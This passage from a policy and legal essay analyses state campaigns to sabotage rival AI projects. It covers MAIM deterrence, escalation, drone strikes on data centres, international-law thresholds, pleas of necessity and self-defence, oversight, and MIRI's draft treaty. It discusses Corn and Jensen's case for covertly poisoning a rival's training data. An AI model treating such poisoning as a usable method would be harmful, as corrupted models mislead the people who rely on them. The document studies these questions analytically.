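Wildeford and Delaney argue that threats of sabotage may fail because the rival can deter them by threatening to retaliate. They point to the American nuclear policy review of 2018, which they read as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The review's actual wording was vaguer. It referred to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure, and did not make clear whether sabotage of a data centre would qualify. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

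Their alternative to MAIM is for the United States to commit in advance to massive retaliation, protect its AI projects and make it hard to tell how advanced they are. They admit this is risky, but do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would also leave the United States a chance of winning the race, which MAIM would rule out.

Threatening massive retaliation would be a poor answer to a campaign of small attacks. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a developer could approach superintelligence by "salami slicing", in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. A saboteur can likewise keep each attack small. Few people would believe a threat to retaliate massively over a three-week outage, and the tenth outage may give the victim little more reason to do so than the ninth did. The victim could announce a limit on the total damage it would tolerate, but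 the attacker might then stay just below that limit or misjudge where it was.

Sabotage can also look more serious than the attacker intended. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. The same data centre may train models, handle payments and store military files. An attacker who meant only to interrupt a training run might appear to have attacked the victim's banks or armed forces.

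The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry most about premature attacks. As Mazarr restates their case, intelligence about a rival's AI progress would hardly be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that waits for better evidence may wait too long, so it has a reason to act on poor evidence. Mazarr also argues that the threat to attack is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That objection applies to destroying a whole industry. A cyber campaign against one leading project would have far fewer targets, but the attacker would still have to rely on poor evidence.

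Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they do about poor visibility, that the race creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* is mostly about the downsides of racing, but it gives their reply some support. It lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and describes it as especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

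The reply is a good answer to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world. It is a weaker defence of a campaign, because each attack adds a chance of war that a race without sabotage would not have. The rival could mistake an intrusion for preparations for war, or an outage could spread to a hospital or a power grid. A campaign makes war less likely overall only if the delay it causes removes more danger than the attacks add, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

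Delaney's probabilities give a rough sense of how the outcomes might divide. His 25 per cent covers only the sequence that ends with the United States backing down. The rest divides like this:

- 30 per cent that China does not expect to be disempowered.
- 28 per cent that it does expect this but does not sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months.
- 17 per cent that it carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down.

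If the sabotage happens at all, Delaney's numbers imply a 40 per cent chance that it fails to change American policy. The United States might respond by moving its projects underground, retaliating in a limited way or simply enduring the attacks. The attacker would then have to decide whether to stop or do something worse. The worst escalation would probably happen at this point, though the 40 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance of war.

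Stealing the rival's models might be a milder alternative for some attackers, since theft destroys nothing and states are used to being spied on. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, said that theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. This could be enough for an attacker that fears domination, but it would make things worse for one that fears superintelligence itself, because two governments would then have the dangerous model.

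### When only physical strikes would work

If a rival learns from each cyberattack, the same methods may eventually cause hardly any more delay. Unless the attacker found a new way in, it would then have to give up, negotiate or turn to physical force. A campaign can therefore exhaust the mildest option without removing the danger that prompted it.

Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions escalates from cyberattacks, followed by hiring criminals to damage data centres or their power and cable connections, then killing leading AI researchers, and then missile strikes. He expects each step to be much less likely than the one before.

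Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want AI projects to reach security level 5, the highest level on RAND's scale, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. With weaker security, rivals could see more of what was going on and disrupt it by cyberattack, so they would have less need of missiles. He also suggests putting data centres in remote places, away from military bases and critical infrastructure, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people.

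It would be hard to persuade a government to leave its most valuable technology open to intruders, and even harder to persuade a company after the thefts of 2026. Weak security also lets in criminals, who have no interest in a stable balance between great powers. But good computer security with poor physical protection could also be dangerous, because it would leave bombing as the easiest way to attack.

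Physical protection may well lag behind. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defences as possible measures. All are costly, and they may not reliably stop a long series of cheap drone attacks or protect the power supply.

Data centres have already become military targets in two wars in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data and services that had existed only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups. The physical attack therefore put the equipment out of action for six months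 or more, much longer than most cyberattacks would, but copies kept elsewhere survived. A developer's saved models would also survive if copies were stored elsewhere.

In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Days later Ukraine struck another data centre, which Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

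According to the Council's article, the strikes will probably have little effect on the global AI race, since Russia is years behind the leaders. The exchange is more useful as an example of retaliation in kind, because Ukraine responded to attacks on one type of building by attacking the same type. It also shows how hard it is to confine retaliation to AI, since two of the Yandex sites ran everyday cloud services as well as AI. But Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for more than four years, so the strikes provide no evidence about whether bombing a data centre would start a war.

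Fear of retaliation may well deter attacks on data centres in the United States and China. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that most of the two countries' data centres will be on their own territory, which should protect them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". That protection depends on the attacker's fear of striking a nuclear power's homeland, so it would be weakest when the attacker most feared what the data centre was about to produce.

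American strategists have begun to discuss such an attack openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. The exercise is one of nine recommendations in a summary that does not mention bombing. A week later, The Star in Malaysia published *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), and other outlets used similar headlines.

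Stokes wanted the government to examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military action, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres, and to work out what intelligence it would need to justify them. The headlines were accurate about what he wanted officials to consider, but could easily suggest that he recommended strikes. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his judgement that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres over how China might use them in future "the height of recklessness".

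Stokes was less worried about cyber sabotage, which he said "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The research on cyber escalation supports him for a single attack in ordinary circumstances. An exercise of the kind he proposes could examine the harder case of repeated attacks if the organisers let the Chinese side respond, gave both sides several more rounds, and made each American cyberattack less effective than the last. The American players would then have to decide what to do when hacking no longer worked and China was still developing its AI.

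## Law and legitimacy when sabotage is repeated

No treaty deals with the sabotage of AI projects, so lawyers judge a campaign by general rules about how states may treat one another. Governments developed most of those rules with border raids and gunboats in mind. Nobody can force the United States or China to obey a court, but the rules still affect how a rival can respond without losing support abroad, and whether the attacker's allies will help it. The rules apply mainly to states, so an AI company that hacked a competitor would be committing an ordinary crime and could not claim a state's right to self-defense.

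### From sovereignty to armed attack

The table applies four legal thresholds, from lowest to highest, to the earlier example of three-week outages, assuming that the outages injure nobody and break no hardware.

| Threshold | What crosses it | One outage | Seventeen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sovereignty | Interference on another state's territory, usually with more than trivial effects | Probably, for states that accept the rule | Almost certainly, for the same states |
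| Prohibited intervention | Coercing a state over a matter it is free to decide | Doubtful | Probably, if the aim is to end its AI project |
| Use of force | Effects comparable to those of conventional weapons | Unlikely | Disputed |
| Armed attack | The gravest uses of force | Very unlikely | Disputed |

At the lowest threshold, a breach of sovereignty, repetition matters only to some governments. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyberattack can break, so twenty intrusions would not break it either. France says that a single unauthorised entry can be enough. Canada, Germany, Norway and several others require effects that are more than negligible. Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality* notes that Canada also counts a series of cyber activities together, even if none would have broken the rule alone. Fifteen hidden faults that each wasted 1 per cent of a rival's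 computing power might therefore break the rule together, even though one alone might be too small to count.

Under the test used by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, an intervention is prohibited if it is coercive and concerns something the victim state is entitled to decide for itself, which would normally include its AI policy. One unexplained fault is hardly coercive, because the victim doesn't know that anyone is demanding anything. Outages that begin whenever AI takes over the research and end when people take it back are much easier to describe as coercion. Coercion can succeed only if the victim understands the demand, but making the demand clear also gives the victim the best evidence against the attacker.

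The two higher thresholds come from the UN Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs (O'Meara 2025, *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*). Most governments look at a cyberattack's effects to decide whether it counts as force. France does not rule out treating an operation as force even if it does no physical damage, depending on who carried it out, how far they got and what they were trying to do.

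Only an armed attack allows the victim to use force in self-defence, and the International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force. But the United States claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force, according to *Self-defence*, a collection of national positions kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. An American government that sabotaged Chinese AI could hardly object if China adopted the same low threshold. Germany and Estonia both say that the victim of a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack may respond with any necessary and proportionate means, not just cyber operations.

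### Adding small attacks together

A rival that has suffered many small attacks might argue that together they amount to one armed attack. Lawyers call this argument the accumulation of events, or sometimes *Nadelstichtaktik*, German for "pinprick tactic". States have used it mostly for cross-border raids that were each too minor to justify a war.

The ICJ has never clearly accepted or rejected the argument that a series of smaller attacks can together amount to an armed attack. In 1986 it considered whether raids across Nicaragua's borders might do so "singly or collectively", but knew too little about them to decide. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ (2003) considered American attacks on Iranian oil installations in the Persian Gulf. The United States said that a missile strike on the tanker *Sea Isle City* in 1987 was the latest in a series of Iranian attacks, which included mines and gunfire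 at helicopters. The Court found too little evidence that Iran had fired the missile. It added that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed specifically at that ship, and that nobody had shown the mines were meant for American vessels. The Court said that "even taken cumulatively", the incidents did not seem to be an armed attack.

That wording suggests that a worse series might have been enough. It also shows how much a victim has to prove. A government that complained of seventeen faults in its training runs would need evidence that they were sabotage, that one state was responsible for all of them, and that this state had targeted the government's projects. If the attacks used the same tools, that might help, since discovering one attack can lead investigators to the others.

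*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by a group of international lawyers, gives more support to the argument that repeated small attacks can together count as an armed attack. According to Angela Morello's *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (Lieber Institute, 2024), the manual's experts would add up smaller cyber operations if there was convincing evidence that they came from one originator, or from several acting in concert. Governments therefore could not avoid the rule by dividing the attacks among themselves. But the experts could not agree whether operations that cause no deaths or destruction can be an armed attack. Most sabotage of AI would be of this kind, and repeating it would prolong the disruption without making it destructive.

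Some governments would go further than the experts. Singapore says that malicious cyber activity can be an armed attack in limited circumstances, even without deaths or destruction. France would add up the effects of separate cyberattacks, including considerable economic damage, when judging whether they amount to an armed attack. NATO's leaders agreed in 2021 that cumulative cyber activities might sometimes reach that threshold. The British position quoted in Defense One (2021) is milder. It says a pattern of brief operations may be one wrongful act "justifying a response", which need not mean force.

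Just Security's contributors want to apply the same logic to all four thresholds. They rely on the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, under which several acts can together amount to a breach. The Commission's commentary seems to confine this rule to inherently systematic wrongs such as apartheid and genocide, but tribunals have since applied it to others, including the gradual seizure of foreign investors' property. Under the articles, such a breach extends back to the first act in the series. An attacker might therefore believe that each of its first nine operations was lawful, then learn after the tenth that all ten were part of a violation.

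Critics worry less about the logic of adding up attacks than about how governments would use it. Christian Tams, an international lawyer, warned that it could become an "open-ended license to use force". Brazil fears a stream of small unilateral military actions that would undermine the UN's collective system, particularly since it is hard to verify who carried out a cyberattack. Morello observes that using armed force in response to temporary disruption looks disproportionate or unnecessary from the outset. If two states are sabotaging each other, each can add up the other's attacks, and they may never agree on who attacked first.

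Repetition strengthens one part of the victim's case for self-defence. Self-defence is supposed to stop an attack, and an outage that has already ended leaves nothing to stop, but after six outages the victim can reasonably expect a seventh. The argument remains untried on purely digital attacks, so Paul Ducheine, a brigadier-general at NATO's Defence College, had to invent a case for the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026). In his scenario, set in 2031, a deadly train collision, riots after a corrupted phone update and a power failure in the Swedish winter lead NATO to declare an armed attack. These events are much more violent than the loss of a training run.

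### Corn and Jensen's case for lawful sabotage

Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, give the fullest legal defence of sabotaging a rival's AI in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024). They start from the premise that AI depends on large, accurate datasets and that China's mass collection of data gives it an advantage. Small changes to this data can greatly alter how an AI system behaves, so the United States might slow China down by data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model trains on.

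They argue that no rule of international law forbids sabotage as such, just as none forbids espionage as such. Poisoning data is unlikely to count as force, but in some circumstances it may be a prohibited intervention. Whether the data is public or private may affect whether the matter is China's alone to decide, but it has little effect on whether the operation is coercive. Coercion depends on the intended result, so the operation might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. They conclude that "carefully crafted precision tools" could impede China without crossing any legal threshold, although they do not advocate using them.

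Corn and Jensen's conclusion fits a single discreet operation much better than a campaign. An attacker trying to stop China from building a superintelligence wants to take a decision away from China, which comes close to the exception Corn and Jensen make. Their defence therefore weakens as the sabotage achieves more.

Governments that treat sovereignty as a binding rule would object much sooner. Corn and Jensen's summary goes directly from force to intervention, which is consistent with the view Corn defended in 2017 that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, not a rule itself. France and Canada reject that view. The CCDCOE's *Use of force* page also mentions a possible duty not to attack other states' critical infrastructure, and a government could say that its largest data centres qualify. An American official who relied on Corn and Jensen would have to accept that China is allowed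 to poison American training data on the same terms.

### What an attacker could plead

If a campaign does break a rule, the attacker needs a justification. That is harder to find if, as Corn and Jensen think, China's AI research is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack and in most cases isn't a prohibited intervention either.

Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaking international law. They must be proportionate, must not involve force and should, where possible, leave the other state able to resume what it was doing. The rules allow for a campaign in one respect, because a state may continue its countermeasures for as long as the original breach lasts. But there must be an original breach, and no treaty or settled custom forbids building a powerful AI.

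An attacker might reply that every state has a duty to prevent activities on its territory from doing serious harm abroad, a duty the ICJ has applied to pollution. A government that let a developer train an uncontrollable AI would arguably violate that duty. Nobody has tested this argument on AI, and it would apply to the attacker's own developers too. If the rival had stolen American models, the United States might respond to the theft, but it would struggle to show that halting the rival's whole project was proportionate.

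Sabotage is also harder to reverse than it looks. A data centre may restart after three weeks, but the rival can't recover the lost time, and if the attacker wins the race in those weeks the loss is permanent. Before taking countermeasures, the attacker is normally supposed to demand compliance and offer to negotiate. There is an exception for urgent cases, and Britain denies that a state must always give notice of a countermeasure in cyberspace, but urgency is a poor excuse for skipping these steps before the twelfth attack. If the sabotage was unlawful, the rival can point to a prior breach, which the attacker cannot, and is entitled to take countermeasures of its own.

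The plea of necessity excuses a state that broke the law because it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided that it did not seriously damage another state's essential interests and had not helped to cause the situation. It applies even if no other state has broken the law. Extinction is a grave enough peril to qualify. In 1997, when Hungary tried to justify abandoning a dam project on the Danube, the ICJ accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain to happen. It rejected Hungary's plea because the perils Hungary feared were too uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them.

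An attacker would face the same two objections. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, which is a grave risk but far from certain. The International Law Commission allows some uncertainty if the available evidence clearly establishes the peril, so this objection might weaken as the evidence improved. The attacker would find it harder to argue that it had no other way to avert the peril. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. An attacker racing to build the same technology would also have helped to cause the peril.

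### Whether a threat can be imminent for years

Anticipatory self-defence has to meet a similar test. The classic formula requires a danger so immediate that there is no time to deliberate. It dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. France accepts self-defence against an attack that is certain and about to begin, but not against one that might come later. Brazil also rejects preventive self-defence, and Germany says it is unlawful to strike a prospective attacker who has not yet started an attack.

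Australia's test is the most helpful to a saboteur. It allows a state to act if an attacker is clearly committed to launching an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. People who fear superintelligence often reason like this, because there may be no defence once the system exists. But a state that is training a model has usually not committed itself to attacking anyone. If the fear is that the developer will lose control, the danger is a possible accident rather than a planned attack.

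Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. An AI model is a less familiar danger than a reactor was, and even specialists disagree about what an AI emergency would look like. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 American national security practitioners, who could not agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

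A campaign complicates the idea of imminence because it might keep a threat imminent, in a narrow sense, for years. Suppose a rival is four weeks away from a dangerous capability, and the attacker starts a three-week outage every three weeks. The rival stays four weeks away for as long as the attacks continue, so the attacker could call the threat imminent before each one.

The claim that the threat is imminent gets weaker with each attack. By the tenth, the attacker has had 27 weeks to negotiate or go to the Security Council, so it can no longer say that it had no time. It would also need new evidence before each attack that the rival was still close to developing dangerous AI. An attacker that started when the rival was two years from that point could not honestly have called the threat imminent.

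Secrecy also undermines a plea of self-defence. Article 51 requires a state to report measures taken in self-defence to the Security Council immediately. Brazil quotes the ICJ's view that a missing report may indicate that the state did not believe it was defending itself. A government that had denied the attacks for two years would have filed no reports.

### Self-defence or coercion

A campaign's political legitimacy depends on whether allies, voters and the people who carry it out accept that it is justified, so a lawful campaign might lack legitimacy and an unlawful one might have it. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues call threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that a state that threatens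 to disrupt it is trying to preserve a balance of power.

The same attack can be both self-defence and unilateral coercion. Self-defence is often unilateral, and forcing someone to stop is coercive even when the cause is good. Hendrycks and Khoja need to show that the rival is seeking dominance, but outsiders can seldom tell. The same training run might be meant for world domination, for commercial products such as office software, or for both. In a campaign, the attacker also has to keep making this judgement long after the emergency that first persuaded its allies.

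Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and they think states will then have little difficulty justifying sabotage at home and abroad. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

A frightening AI accident might quickly change the norm against sabotage, but the nuclear comparison supports only part of the prediction. People came to accept that rivals would keep weapons they hoped never to use, not that rivals would attack repeatedly in peacetime. A norm that permitted sabotage would also allow opponents to sabotage the attacker's own projects, so governments that expect to lead in AI may be slow to endorse it.

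An attacker that keeps building the technology it denies to others has the weakest claim to be defending everybody. Jacob Stokes's recommendations for CNAS show how easily a government could end up in this position. Besides the exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project, they include preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. That is a coherent way to pursue national advantage, but a government would have difficulty convincing neutral countries that it was protecting them from a technology too dangerous to exist.

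### Users, overseers and staff

Sabotage can also harm people who have nothing to do with the AI race. An attack on a data centre may interrupt a hospital's records or a small firm's payroll along with the training run. A hospital can get through one outage with paper forms, but repeated outages put its patients in much more danger. Germany counts indirect injuries and deaths when it decides whether a cyber operation was an armed attack. An attacker that wanted to stay below that threshold would therefore have to track harm at places it could barely monitor.

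The laws of war, which require armies to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, generally apply only once there is an armed conflict. A peacetime sabotage campaign might therefore be subject to less specific rules than a bombing raid. If a targeted data centre belonged to an ally's company or stood on an ally's territory, the attacker would also have to explain the attack to that ally.

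Domestic oversight is easiest to arrange for a single operation. In the United States, the president must approve covert action in writing and inform the congressional intelligence committees. The Pentagon usually notifies Congress within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. But one presidential approval can cover a programme that lasts for years, as Stuxnet did under two presidents. The lawmakers who know about it cannot discuss it in public, and they depend largely on the agency running the programme to tell them whether it works. That dependence is a serious weakness, because the Obama administration's estimate of the delay from Stuxnet was roughly ten times the delay inferred from Iran's uranium production.

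A legislature could require an outside estimate of the damage and fresh approval after a set number of attacks. This would give sceptics regular chances to end the campaign, but more people would know about it. Allied governments may know even less than legislators. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get Stuxnet into Natanz, and that the Dutch government had not been told.

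The people who carry out the sabotage also have to accept it. Critch warns that a plan for unilateral force drives away cooperative staff. This applies less to intelligence agencies than to AI companies, whose models and experts a government might want for its attacks. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. An open-ended contract to sabotage other AI researchers would probably be at least as divisive, although staff who feared extinction might volunteer.

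### What people say in surveys

No published poll seems to have asked a representative sample whether their government should sabotage a foreign AI project. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes the nearest thing, a small experiment with 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI. About half of them imagined being the American president while a Chinese AI rapidly improved itself. In this scenario, China was days or weeks from giving the system control of its military, and every adviser recommended a strike. Thirty-eight per cent of this group authorised the strike.

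That is about eight people. With such a small group, the figure for similar readers could be anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent, and it is very weak evidence about the general public. The question also concerned a military strike in an extreme emergency. More people might approve of a cyberattack, which sounds milder, or fewer might approve if they heard that it would have to happen seventeen times a year. Those who had read the scenario also thought cooperation between the two countries was more likely, putting the chance of a mutual pause in AI development within a century at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent among the others.

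Larger surveys cover related questions. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall, Gallup) reports that 39 per cent of Americans support developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53 per cent if other countries build them first. Support for sabotage might rise in the same way if people believed that a rival was already doing it. The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leaned towards caution over speed in AI development, and most put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Someone with those views might support sabotage, a treaty or both.

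### Sabotage as enforcement of an agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give sabotage a much firmer legal basis. It would ban training above a fixed amount of computation and put all but the smallest clusters of AI chips under supervision. Article XII lists "cyber operations to sabotage AI development" among the protective actions members could take against anyone who tried to build a superintelligence.

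For countries that joined, this would solve several of the problems above. A member that secretly carried out a forbidden training run would have broken a clear promise, so the others would have the prior breach that countermeasures require. Every member, including the state carrying out the sabotage, would have given up the same technology. Members would also agree in advance not to retaliate for a measured protective action or treat it as a provocation.

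The draft treaty is meant to make sabotage a last resort. A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's executive council calls for an inspection, the suspected site must open within 24 hours. Trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council come before any attack, except in emergencies. The attacking state must then publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

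These rules would make a long secret campaign very awkward. If each of seventeen disruptions counted as a separate protective action, each would need its own statement and review. Under the draft, the attacker could delay a statement for security reasons but should issue it as soon as security permits. Unlike a victim of covert sabotage, the target would at least know who was attacking and how to end the attacks.

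The review is weaker than it looks because, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would at first consist of the United States and China and act by unanimous consent. The United States could apparently block a finding that its own sabotage of a Chinese project had gone too far. An earlier draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, would have required the council to report its reviews to a conference of all the members, but the later draft omits this. The duty to protect civilians is also loose, since it applies "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

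Force against countries that never joined is harder to justify legally. A treaty does not bind states that reject it, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, so members could not make such force lawful by agreeing among themselves. The draft nevertheless allows protective actions against non-members and against members that have withdrawn. For these it relies on self-defence under Article 51, which raises the dispute about imminence again. A large coalition would still have more political legitimacy than one government acting alone, particularly if its members had stopped their own projects.

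Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. MIRI's summary outlines how the United States and China might work up to it in stages, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Two governments that were already sabotaging each other's data centres would find even that promise hard to make.
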